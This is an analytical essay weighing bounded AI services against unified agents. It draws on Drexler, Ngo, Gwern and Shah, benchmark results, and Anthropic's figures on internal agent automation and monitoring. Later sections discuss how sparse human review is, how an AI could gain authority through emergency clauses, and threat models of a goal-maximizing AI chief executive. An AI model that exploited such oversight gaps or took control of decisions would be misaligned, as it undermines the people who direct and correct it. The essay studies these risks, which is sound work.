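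Ngo's version of this objection is about efficiency. He thought a single system able to pick up new tasks as fast as people do would have an advantage, because nobody would need to keep retraining it. He thought meta-learning, the ability to learn how to learn, fitted badly with Drexler's model. He wrote that a system with this ability would seem to be the kind of AGI people usually worry about, rather than a service.

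He was right about the efficiency. A current language model can follow an unfamiliar laboratory protocol after reading it once. But a system that learns fast can still be a service, since it can learn something new and finish its job within the same hour.

### Choosing what to learn from

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that systems learn better when they choose their own data. A system learns little from most new examples because they resemble ones it already handles well, but it can learn a lot from a single unfamiliar one. For example, a program trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from another cat photo than from another dog photo.

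The new dishes show how large the difference can be. Suppose a reference compound starts to kill cells at some dose between 0 and 100 micrograms, and each test shows only whether the cells survive one dose. A fixed plan that has to locate the lethal dose to within 1 microgram must test 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. An adaptive plan starts at 50. If the cells die it tries 25, and if they live it tries 75. Each test halves the remaining range, so seven are enough. To narrow the range to a fraction ε of its original width, the two plans need

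fixed: 1/ε − 1 tests; adaptive: log₂(1/ε) tests, rounded up.

For a result a hundred times more precise, the fixed plan needs 9,999 tests and the adaptive plan needs 14.

Noisy measurements usually shrink the advantage. Suppose the laboratory has 100 tests with which to compare cells from two donors, and the results have a standard deviation of 1 for one donor and 3 for the other. The variance of the estimated difference is 1/n₁ + 9/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tests on each donor's cells. An equal split gives a variance of 0.20. A system that detects the unequal spread early and ends up running 25 tests on the less variable cells and 75 on the others lowers the variance to 0.16, a useful but much smaller advantage of 20 percent.

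Adaptive plans can also be slower. If each test takes a week and the laboratory has enough dishes to run all the tests at once, the fixed plan gives an answer after one week and the halving plan after seven. A compromise is to test nine evenly spaced doses in the first week, then nine more in the second week within the tenth of the range identified from the first results, for a total of 18 tests.

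None of these plans needs an agent with a lasting goal. The halving plan is a bounded job of seven tests, and the company could order the two-week plan as two separate jobs. Gwern's argument does count against services that must learn from whatever data their users happen to produce. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of what happens after such a mistake. A system trained on those records may fail badly outside routine use.

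### Learning from the whole fleet

In section 16 of his report, Drexler answers that a system learns slowly if it learns only from its own experience. If N systems do similar work and pool their experience with a central developer, as self-driving cars do, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each bears only 1/N of the cost of training. His example was Tesla, which he said was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. He argued that cars that learned only from their own driving could not compete in performance or safety.

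Pooling also makes human help practical. Suppose a car needs five minutes of advice on each of 500 common situations. Teaching one car would take about 42 hours, which no owner would accept. The same advice shared among 10,000 cars takes 15 seconds per car.

Drexler can rely on central upgrades because he separates learning from competence. In section 2, he observes that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already being able to do the work. Humans learn and work with the same brain, but developers can release a fixed system to do the work while another system learns from the first one's records.

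He also argues that if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any one of N systems encounters it is at most 1/N. This holds only if the correction arrives before a second system encounters the same problem. If the fleet encounters the problem r times a day and the correction takes U days, about 1 + rU encounters happen before the correction arrives. If a fleet of 10,000 cars encounters the problem once a day and the correction takes two weeks, that makes about 15 encounters, so each car's chance is 0.15 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Pooling experience across the fleet still works much better than having each car learn separately, because a single car would encounter the problem about once in 27 years and would have almost no chance to learn from it.

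More experience does not always provide more information, though. Ten thousand cars driving on dry roads gather very little data about ice. Developers can send a few cars to icy roads, which is Gwern's adaptive sampling done centrally. They can also use data from other settings. Drexler points out that a system trained on road traffic may rarely see a child run after a ball, whereas playgrounds supply many examples.

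Section 16 is a good argument against agents that don't share what they learn, but it doesn't favor services over unified agents, because a company that makes ten thousand unified agents can pool their experience too.

In his summary of Drexler, Shah objected to separating learning from competence, because the agents that people worry about may learn or plan while in use. Their training may continue, they may have learned how to learn, or they may have an external memory for planning. Such memory is now common. An agent's parameters can stay fixed between releases while a note about the new dishes changes how it interprets the next result. Shah was concerned about safety, but his point also supports the case for services, because a fixed model with external memory can adapt without waiting for an upgrade.

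### When an upgrade comes too late

Whether to wait depends on how long the new condition lasts, how long an upgrade takes and how much one system's experience helps the others. Suppose each system meets the condition once a day and must meet it k times to learn it. Let s run from 0, if one system's experience is useless to the others, to 1, if it is as good as their own. A system that learns alone is ready after k days. A pooled upgrade is ready after

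k / (1 + s(N − 1)) + U days,

where U is the time needed to train, test and distribute it. Neither is any use if the condition has already passed.

A city might introduce new temporary lane markings that a car must see 200 times before it can read them reliably. If each car sees them once a day, a fleet of 10,000 cars collects 200 sightings in about half an hour. If upgrading the fleet then takes two weeks, every car can read the markings after about 14 days, while a car learning alone needs 200 days.

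The fleet also makes fewer mistakes than cars that learn separately would. If untrained cars misread one marking in 20, the fleet makes 7,000 mistakes before the upgrade. If separate learners start at the same error rate and improve steadily to zero errors over 200 sightings, they make five mistakes each, or 50,000 altogether.

This result depends heavily on k. A car that needed only three sightings would be ready in three days, eleven days before the upgrade. Pooling looked especially strong in 2019 because learning systems then needed many examples. As systems come to need fewer examples, the time an upgrade takes matters more.

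An emergency favors learning on the spot. Suppose a flood cuts the power to the drug company's sample store, where eight freezers hold liver tissue at −80 °C. The tissue spoils above −60 °C, which should take 12 hours according to the manual. An agent that controls the laboratory's robots finds that one freezer has warmed by 4 °C in the first hour, perhaps because of a worn seal. At that rate its contents have four hours left, so the agent empties it first. Data from ten thousand other freezers could not have shown that this one would warm so quickly, and an upgrade two weeks later would come too late to save the tissue.

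The agent is still a bounded service. Its job ends when the samples are safe or the power returns, and almost everything it learned that is worth keeping can be recorded in a request to replace the seal.

The dishes fall between these cases. Other laboratories buy them too, so their results are worth pooling, and the problem will last as long as the supplier uses the new plastic. But the company can't accept a month of misleading results while it waits for an upgrade, so it would want a local correction this week and one based on pooled results later.

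Automated AI development should make upgrades faster, as Drexler expects, but testing limits how much. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 attempts, developers need about 3,000 attempts without an error, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. A large fleet can make that many attempts in a day, but a single laboratory may need years. An agent that acts immediately on what it learns skips this testing, so a faulty thermometer could lead it to empty the wrong freezer first.

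### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 simple video games used to test adaptation to unfamiliar conditions. Each is played on a grid of colored cells with a few keys or mouse clicks. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

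The score for a level is based on the square of the ratio between the number of actions a typical person needs and the number the AI system needs. If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. Reasoning between actions doesn't count against the score, so the test measures how much experience a system needs, much like k in the race against an upgrade. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered including it only if at least two finished it. When the test launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

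Part of the difficulty was keeping track of what had already happened. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, had run an untrained program on a preview of the test. The program mapped the states it reached and explored them systematically. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time.

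Language models also improved when they could remember more. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July under the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when OpenAI kept that reasoning and summarized older material to save space, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that its standard setup leaves out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair.

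ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups ARC Prize now reports. In the standard setup, a model can keep written notes of its choice throughout a game. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations, using features from the model's developer. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November models' standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and ARC Prize lists their highest scores.

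| Model | Released | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two OpenAI models got their highest scores with the adapted setup. With it, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels, so at least in these games it learned from less experience than people do. But its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished it.

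Other developers have raised scores by changing the software around a model. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent. Such gains can be hard to interpret because the software's developers may build their own knowledge of the games into it. In the foundation's early tests, software from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. Somebody had foreseen the first game's difficulties, and a test of unforeseen conditions should exclude that kind of preparation.

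Adapting to new conditions no longer requires the largest companies' models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an open-source system that runs offline won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent.

These games test how well an agent adapts to new conditions better than they test how well it adapts to changing ones. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, and the rules stay the same while the player works them out. In a flooded sample store, conditions keep changing while the agent works out what to do. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have closed-ended goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

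### Starting fresh after each job

The models learned each game by reasoning and keeping notes, and their task ended with the last level. A bounded service can do the same, which answers much of Ngo's objection. The results fit less well with Drexler's expert who performs without learning, because the models had to learn in order to perform.

The games can't measure what a system loses by starting fresh after each job. Their designers wanted every game to be new, so they checked for pairs that were too similar, meaning one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. Remembering one game was therefore unlikely to help much with the next.

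Jobs in the liver programme have far more in common. If a service needs two hours to learn how the new dishes behave and starts fresh on each of 50 jobs, it spends 100 hours learning the same thing. If it leaves a note that takes a minute to read, the total is under three hours. A service that keeps such notes is still bounded, as long as the notes contain no unfinished aims.

Some knowledge is hard to put in a note. The two OpenAI models in the table scored 37 and 30 points lower when they had to rely on the notes they chose to keep. This probably overstates the loss for longer jobs, because models in the standard setup depend on their notes after every action, while the liver programme's planners hand over once a month. The setups also differ in how they handle long conversations. Still, the gap is evidence against chains of tiny services that exchange only readable text, which is the easiest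 kind of exchange for people to audit. A single service could instead keep its hidden reasoning for the whole job and delete it at the end.

A system can also adapt by changing its parameters during a job. In test-time training, it trains briefly on a problem's examples before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this method scored 53.5 percent in a 2024 competition on an earlier set of ARC puzzles. Because the system modifies itself, it resembles Drexler's AGI agent more closely than a model with a notebook does. But its developers can discard the altered copy after each puzzle, so that the changes don't carry over to the next one.

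Continual learning goes further, because the system keeps its changes and continues training as it works. It might learn patterns in one laboratory's cells that nobody could describe in a log. But it might also lose old skills as it learns new ones, and each change takes it further from the version its developers tested. The company would have to pay to repeat some of those tests, although it could still send its records to the developers for the next general upgrade.

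Continual learning would be most valuable at a site with lasting peculiarities that notes can't capture and other sites don't share. A system that had worked there for years could do significantly better than a fresh service, even one with a full set of records. But the company could save the updated parameters at the end of each job and load them for the next. The system would keep what it had learned without needing a goal that outlasted the job.

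## Human goals and attention as the limit on services

Even a service that adapts well starts work on the liver programme when someone at the company makes a request, and finishes when someone accepts the result. Both steps take human attention, and buying more computing power does not give the company's directors more hours in the week. Critics of services therefore expect people to become the slowest part of the process. They expect a unified agent to get more done because it needs less direction.

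### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the most that a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, human direction accounts for a fraction h of it, and AI makes the remaining work s times faster. The job now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so the total speedup is

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/h.

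Suppose choosing a protein for the liver programme takes 1,000 hours, and the directors spend 50 of those hours saying what they want and judging the results. Then h is 5 percent, and the total speedup can't exceed a factor of 20, even if the services work instantly.

| Speedup of the services' work | Total speedup | Human share of the time left | Further speedup from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
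| None | 1 | 5% | 1.05 times |
| 10 times | 6.9 | 34% | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 84% | 6.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 98% | 54 times |

The last column matters most to the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Removing the directors saves almost no time while the services are slow, but nearly all of it once they are fast, so a company might accept an AI system that makes worse decisions than its directors but makes them immediately. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed, and a firm that keeps that person will lose to rivals that have removed theirs.

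Trading is an extreme case because a price may last only microseconds, whereas a choice of protein stays useful for years. Services also require fewer steps from humans than Gwern's tools, because services can take actions themselves.

Amdahl's law applies to unified agents too, since somebody has to tell them what to do. An agent would have an advantage under this law only if it needed less direction than services would. If an agent could choose the protein with 20 hours of the directors' time instead of 50, its maximum speedup would be 50 times instead of 20. If the rest of the work were ten times faster, the total speedup would be 8.5 times for the agent and 6.9 for services, a difference few clients would notice. If it were a hundred times faster, the speedups would be 34 and 17.

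A coordinating service can write the requests to the other services, so the directors don't have to. The extra 30 hours would therefore go mostly to approvals between stages. Whether that time is a disadvantage of services depends on how many of those approvals are worth having.

### Guidance that adds value

Drexler replies that much human direction isn't a delay. He writes in section 12 of his report that developing a service starts with understanding its purpose, which developers learn from requests, inferred preferences and experience of the service in use. In section 23 he adds that in most applications human guidance is "typically essential to the value and safety of products". If a director skipped the decision that patients must be able to take the drug at home, the programme would finish sooner but produce the wrong drug.

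He is right about decisions of that kind. But the reply doesn't address the hours a director spends checking that a service has added up a budget correctly, or the limited time available for decisions that do need a person.

In section 24, Drexler gives a different reply for basic AI research. He distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring. People who participate do some of the steps themselves, so the work may have to wait for them. People who guide research set its objectives and assess its results, and people who monitor it look for signs of danger, such as an odd use of resources. Research can continue during guidance and monitoring. In the formula, h then counts only participation, which he regards as optional, so h could fall to zero.

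Research on better training methods suits this arrangement because a clear score can guide the work between human assessments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a Claude model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People chose the goal and the measure, and then had no reason to intervene.

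Without such a score, letting AI work without waiting for people avoids delays but leads to wasted work. Suppose a research team reviews its direction every Friday. If AI does the work a hundred times faster, a wrong decision on Monday can lead to almost two years' worth of misdirected research, measured at the old pace, before anyone corrects it, and the company still has to pay for the computing.

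Drexler doesn't extend this reply to applications such as the liver programme, many of which he expects to need extensive human involvement. For those he relies on getting more done with each hour of human attention.

### Asking people less often

In Section 22 of his report, Drexler proposes training AI systems to predict what people would approve of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had remarked that almost everything ever written is about "people doing things, and other people having opinions about it". Drexler would train on news, fiction, legal codes and court records, and would ask the public to devise cases that the model would get wrong. Such a model could draft the company's requests, fill in the obvious requirements and flag the others for clarification.

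A service could also use the model to decide when to ask people. Drexler expects predictions of what people care about to be more reliable than predictions of what they will approve. Suppose a service considers recruiting trial patients through their employers. The model may not be able to predict whether the directors would agree, but it can predict that they would want a say, so the service asks them. The model may be equally unable to predict which color of sample label they prefer, but it can predict that they wouldn't mind either way, so the service picks one.

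The rule for a single decision is simple. If p is the chance that the directors would object, L is the loss their objection would prevent, and c is the cost of their time, asking is worthwhile when

pL > c.

Suppose that asking a director about a decision takes six minutes of the director's time, which costs $30. If a reagent order has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste $500, the expected loss is $5, so the service should go ahead without asking. If a rule about which patients to enrol has the same chance of being wrong but a mistake would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000, so the service should ask.

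Now suppose the directors' 50 hours consist of 500 such six-minute decisions, and they review only 50 of them. Their share of the original time falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 200. If the services do everything else, including the other 450 decisions, a hundred times faster, the whole job speeds up 67 times instead of 17.

The company's loss depends on how it picks the 50 decisions for the directors to review. Suppose the directors would have objected to ten of the 500. A random sample includes one of the ten on average, and about 35 percent of the time it includes none. If an approval model ranks the decisions by how likely the directors are to object, and eight of the ten are in its top 50, the directors miss only two. But the model rated those two as likely to be approved, and it will probably make the same mistakes on the next project.

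The company could keep ten of the 50 reviews for random picks, to learn how often the model is wrong. But even if the other 40 reviews found eight of the bad decisions, ten random picks from the remaining 460 would have only about a 4 percent chance of finding either of the two they missed. It might take years of projects to measure the rate of such rare mistakes.

This arithmetic leaves out some losses. A model trained on the company's documents couldn't have predicted the directors' objection to a hospital infusion, because their reason had never been written down. They might have thought of it only when they saw the proposal. Drexler also notes that predicting whether people would approve of a result is different from predicting the result. An approval model could reject a plan intended to stop rival laboratories' research and still pass one that stopped it by accident.

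Human review can also make results worse. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the humans' own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong decisions but also reverses one right decision in a hundred. If ten of 500 decisions are wrong, the reviewer corrects five and spoils about five, for no gain. If only two are wrong, the reviewer corrects one and spoils about five, so the company would do better without the review.

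In chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but here the directors decide what the drug is for, so a director who rejects a hospital infusion isn't making an error that a better program would avoid.

### Ends, projects and checks

People set the liver programme's final ends, choose its projects and check its finished work. The final ends are what the company wants for its own sake, such as a safe drug that patients can take at home. Choosing projects means deciding which proteins, compounds and trials to fund. All three tasks take people's attention, but services can take over some of them much more safely than others.

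Checks are the easiest work to hand over to services because someone has already set the standard. A service that tests a toxicity predictor against known compounds may make mistakes, but it doesn't decide what counts as toxic. When a check has no settled standard, as when checking the choice of protein, it becomes another judgment about which projects are worth pursuing.

A service can choose a company's projects as long as the company's stated goals determine the choice. Suppose one drug would give 10,000 patients an extra year of life each, and another would give 1,000 patients an extra twelve. The second adds 2,000 more years in total, but the first helps ten times as many people. If the company hasn't specified which matters more, a service that picks either drug adds a goal of its own. It could instead ask the directors. Their answer would take a few minutes and settle many later choices,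 so the need for direction should fall as the programme goes on. An agent that starts work unasked makes more of these choices than one that waits for a request, but the same limit applies to it.

A service can help with final ends too, by interviewing the directors, pointing out where their wishes conflict and drafting a statement of the goal. It becomes a source of goals when its own version prevails over theirs. The ends still belong to the directors if, after a disagreement, they cross out a line and the services change what they work towards accordingly. An approval model that nobody consults any more is a doubtful case, since it may still serve what the directors wanted two years ago.

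Services can take over almost all checks and most choices of projects without setting goals of their own. A unified agent could save clients more attention only by also choosing their final goals, which few clients would want.

The main exception is a client whose goal needs no interpretation. Somebody who wants only a larger bank balance can state the whole goal in one sentence, and the balance measures success. The argument from attention is strongest here, because directing an open-ended agent would take almost no time. But a series of monthly trading jobs would take little more, perhaps a minute for each renewal. Most of the client's attention would go to checking the system's methods, to make sure that it wasn't crashing a market to profit from the fall, and a client who skipped those checks would be passing the risk to other people.

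### What people still do at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how human work changes as AI takes over more of a job. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

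The eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in useful work, as Anthropic acknowledges. It is better evidence that people now give less attention to each piece of work. If an engineer spent a fifth of the day reviewing code in 2024 and now spends the whole day reviewing eight times as much, each line gets only five-eighths of the attention it used to.

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law because human code review has become a bottleneck there. It has responded much as Drexler would, by having Claude review every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Employees also have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so choosing among them now takes more of their limited attention.

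In one test of such choices, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher was about to pursue an unhelpful direction and asked models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Nobody can tell beforehand which kind of moment it is, so a company that let the model decide every time would avoid many unhelpful directions but also abandon many good ideas.

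The division between choosing goals and carrying them out was clearer when Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Two researchers had already spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and the score had not measured whether it would.

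In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90 percent, but was fully autonomous in none of the work measured, KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported. The share it led had been under 1 percent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models studied how people and AI did them and rated the level of automation. The 26 percent is therefore Claude's assessment of its own role, but some bias in the ratings wouldn't explain such a large rise since February.

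People inspect very little of the agents' activity, according to the same figures. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made over a billion decisions that month. According to KSL, an automated system screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and IT之家 reports that only the 50 or so most urgent reached a person. That is about one transcript for every 4.5 million decisions. Anthropic has put Drexler's scheme into practice on a large scale, but for monitoring, and a screen for dangerous actions can let through any amount of harmless work that nobody needed.

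Anthropic's engineers also step in less often while an agent works. A summary of a staff study, *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, reports that human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1 and that the number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose 116 percent. If each turn takes as long as before, a job that human turns had limited to a 20-fold speedup could now reach a 30-fold speedup.

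*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) describes a study of millions of interactions outside the company with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users let the agent do more by itself but also monitored it actively, and the agent often stopped to ask for clarification. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to guiding and monitoring, as Drexler recommends. The software has since moved in the same direction. On August 14, 2026, Claude Code stopped asking most subscribers to approve each action, and a classifier now approves most actions for them, according to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026). People still spend a lot of time on the work, and another Anthropic study found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

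The resulting speedup in research is harder to estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which need the least human judgment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

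By Amdahl's law, progress would be twice as fast if half of the work became instantaneous and the other half took as long as before. Human decisions may make up only part of the slow half, since researchers also wait for training runs. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the prediction that human attention will soon stop progress, but it isn't evidence for unified agents over services, because nobody compared the two.

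### The search by 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted to edit genes. The agents worked for a total of almost 20,000 hours. If people needed only a day or two to direct the search, it would be an example of a little human attention guiding a large amount of AI work.

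Counting the hours of direction wouldn't show how much people contributed, though. A biologist could tell 950 agents in one sentence which family of enzymes to look at, and that sentence might contribute more than a week of their searching. If people decided where to look, they supplied the most valuable part of choosing the project and the agents supplied the labor, which is the arrangement Drexler describes. If the agents decided, then agents can already make some of those choices. Either way, the search was a bounded job of 21 hours, so it gives no evidence that a lasting goal would have helped. The agents also left the slower work to others, and in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do.

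## Competition and conflict

The drug company can make decisions slowly while nobody else is working on a liver drug. Once a rival starts a similar programme, it may get ahead while the directors deliberate, especially if it leaves such decisions to an AI system. Critics of services expect this pressure to push people out of decision-making, whether or not anyone thinks that is wise. Drexler replies in section 27 of his report that the pressure is strong for tactical decisions but weak for strategic ones.

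### Tactics and strategy

Drexler concedes that competition will drive people to let AI systems act directly on tactical decisions when the systems decide better than people, counting both speed and quality. His examples include controlling vehicles, launching defensive missiles and trading on financial markets. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, which leaves no time for discussion.

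Strategic plans guide action for months or years, so their quality matters more than the speed of choosing them. Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead offer people excellent options. It could narrow these using the Pareto criterion, which rejects an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This doesn't require knowing how the client weighs one benefit against another. Suppose the system finds three ways to run the liver trial. The first takes three years and costs $40 million, the second takes two years and costs $60 million, and the third takes three years and costs $65 million. The system drops the third because the first is cheaper and just as fast. The choice between the other two depends on what a year is worth to the company, so the directors make it.

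People can also approve a fast response long before anyone needs it. Drexler points to US nuclear strategy, which provides for swift and overwhelming counterstrikes but which planners have revised over decades. Similarly, the directors could decide in March that if the rival's drug wins approval first, the company's services will immediately start recruiting patients whom that drug does not help. Drexler expects few events to demand a large change of strategy faster than people can think, particularly if leaders have had excellent advice beforehand. If such an event did occur, a leader could scan a list of good options and pick one by instinct. He also says that approved strategies could allow "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances".

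This last allowance weakens his case. A strategy that lets an AI system do almost anything in an emergency gives that system control when control matters most. Someone also has to decide what counts as an emergency, and if people have no time for that either, the system decides how much authority it has.

### The price of a human decision

A decision is tactical if it loses its value quickly compared with the time a person needs to review it. Suppose the value halves every h hours and the review takes d hours. If the review improves the decision by a fraction g, it is worth the wait when

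(1 + g) × 2^(−d/h) > 1, or g > 2^(d/h) − 1.

The table applies this to three decisions, with invented but plausible times.

| Decision | Value halves in | Review takes | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a share | 1 second | 5 seconds | 3,100% |
| Disconnecting a computer under attack | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 19% |
| Choosing a protein | 2 years | 1 week | 0.7% |

High-frequency trading is a good example for the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, because a firm that waits for people can't keep up with rivals that don't. Gwern writes that nobody wants excellent advice on which stock to buy for the next few microseconds. No trader could make a purchase 32 times as valuable by thinking about it for five seconds.

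One reviewer of Drexler's report expected human checks to delay a cancer cure by between hours and months, and could not think of a realistic case where such a delay would give people a strong reason to use an agent. A reader suggested high-speed trading as an example and brought up the flash crash of 2010, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators thought unsupervised trading programs had contributed to the crash, though others credited the same programs with the quick recovery.

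Gwern's example of the danger is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. A firm could not keep many people in its trading process and stay profitable, so when something went wrong, people had trouble finding the fault before the losses mounted. Firms accept this risk because putting people back would cost them money every day, while a disaster might never happen.

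### Rivals who delegate more

A week's review is justified if it improves the protein by only 0.7 percent, but people may be unable to achieve even that. Gwern expects human overseers to lose their skills, like drivers who follow satellite navigation, until they correct fewer mistakes than they introduce. He doubts that human pilots still make airliners safer. AI systems can already outdo experts at some choices that look strategic. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human researchers, though the tasks had clear scores.

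Advanced chess partly supports Drexler. Gwern reports that people ended up contributing mainly by preparing their programs' opening moves and looking for new ones. They left the timed moves to the programs and kept the untimed preparation, but only because they could still add something to it.

Drexler's remaining defense is that handing over strategic decisions brings only slight benefits and increasing risks. Slight benefits can add up, though. Suppose human review never improves an ordinary decision, but does prevent a ruinous mistake that the AI system would otherwise make once in 100 decisions. Each review costs 0.7 percent of the decision's value, and the gains from successive decisions multiply. After 50 decisions, a rival that skips the reviews and avoids ruin is ahead by a factor of

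1.007^50 ≈ 1.42.

A company that skips the reviews has a 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, chance of avoiding ruin. If it survives, it ends up 42 percent ahead of a careful company, so on average it has 0.99^50 × 1.42, or about 86 percent, of what the careful company has. The careful company is right to keep its reviewers. But if it has ten rivals that all skip the reviews, about six of them will probably pull 42 percent ahead, and its shareholders may pay more attention to those six than to the four that failed. Competition can therefore reward handing over strategic decisions even when doing so is a bad bet.

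### An AI chief executive

Ngo thought people would lose control of strategic decisions for a simpler reason. If a chief executive cannot improve on one AI system's advice, or on how another system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them. He expected the separate systems to then merge into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

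Shah accepted the point for surgery and some military uses, where decisions have to be fast. For strategy, he weakly expected people to stay in charge of companies, with AI advisers doing most of the work, at least until the world had solved problems like cancer and global poverty. He compared this to how he used Google Maps, almost always following its directions but checking that they didn't lead to a closed road. He also considered whether companies with AI chief executives would outcompete the rest, and answered that a person who only checks the advice need not slow a company down much.

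Ngo replied that a person who could only press a stop button while an AI system acted freely would not be in charge in any sense that mattered. The system would be like a present-day chief executive, and people would be like its board of directors. This worried him because he saw chief executives as the people most like maximizers. They have a clear measure of success and can do almost anything to improve it, including entering new countries and influencing politics. Nearly all of their work is thinking, so advising a company well is about as hard as running it. Shah agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but he thought people had considerably more control over human chief executives than they would have over a superintelligent system pursuing a long-term goal.

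A company board is a good comparison for human oversight of an AI chief executive, and boards can do more than stop an executive. They can appoint one for a fixed term, limit spending, and reserve decisions such as mergers for themselves. An AI chief executive with a one-year mandate on those conditions would be both a bounded agent service and a unified agent. Its success would show that a company can do without a human executive. Showing that the company needed a unified agent would require comparing the AI executive with a set of planning, reviewing and coordinating services that had just as much freedom from human approval. There is little evidence on AI managers so far. In the shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran, an AI manager supervising the shopkeeping agent helped little.

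Ngo's prediction further weakens Drexler's forecast that senior leaders will keep their authority. Drexler makes an exception for leaders who are "forcibly dislodged", perhaps because more powerful people no longer trust them. In a company, those people are the directors and shareholders, and executives often lose their trust by falling behind a competitor. Drexler's exception therefore covers the case Ngo had in mind.

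### When fast actions add up to a strategy

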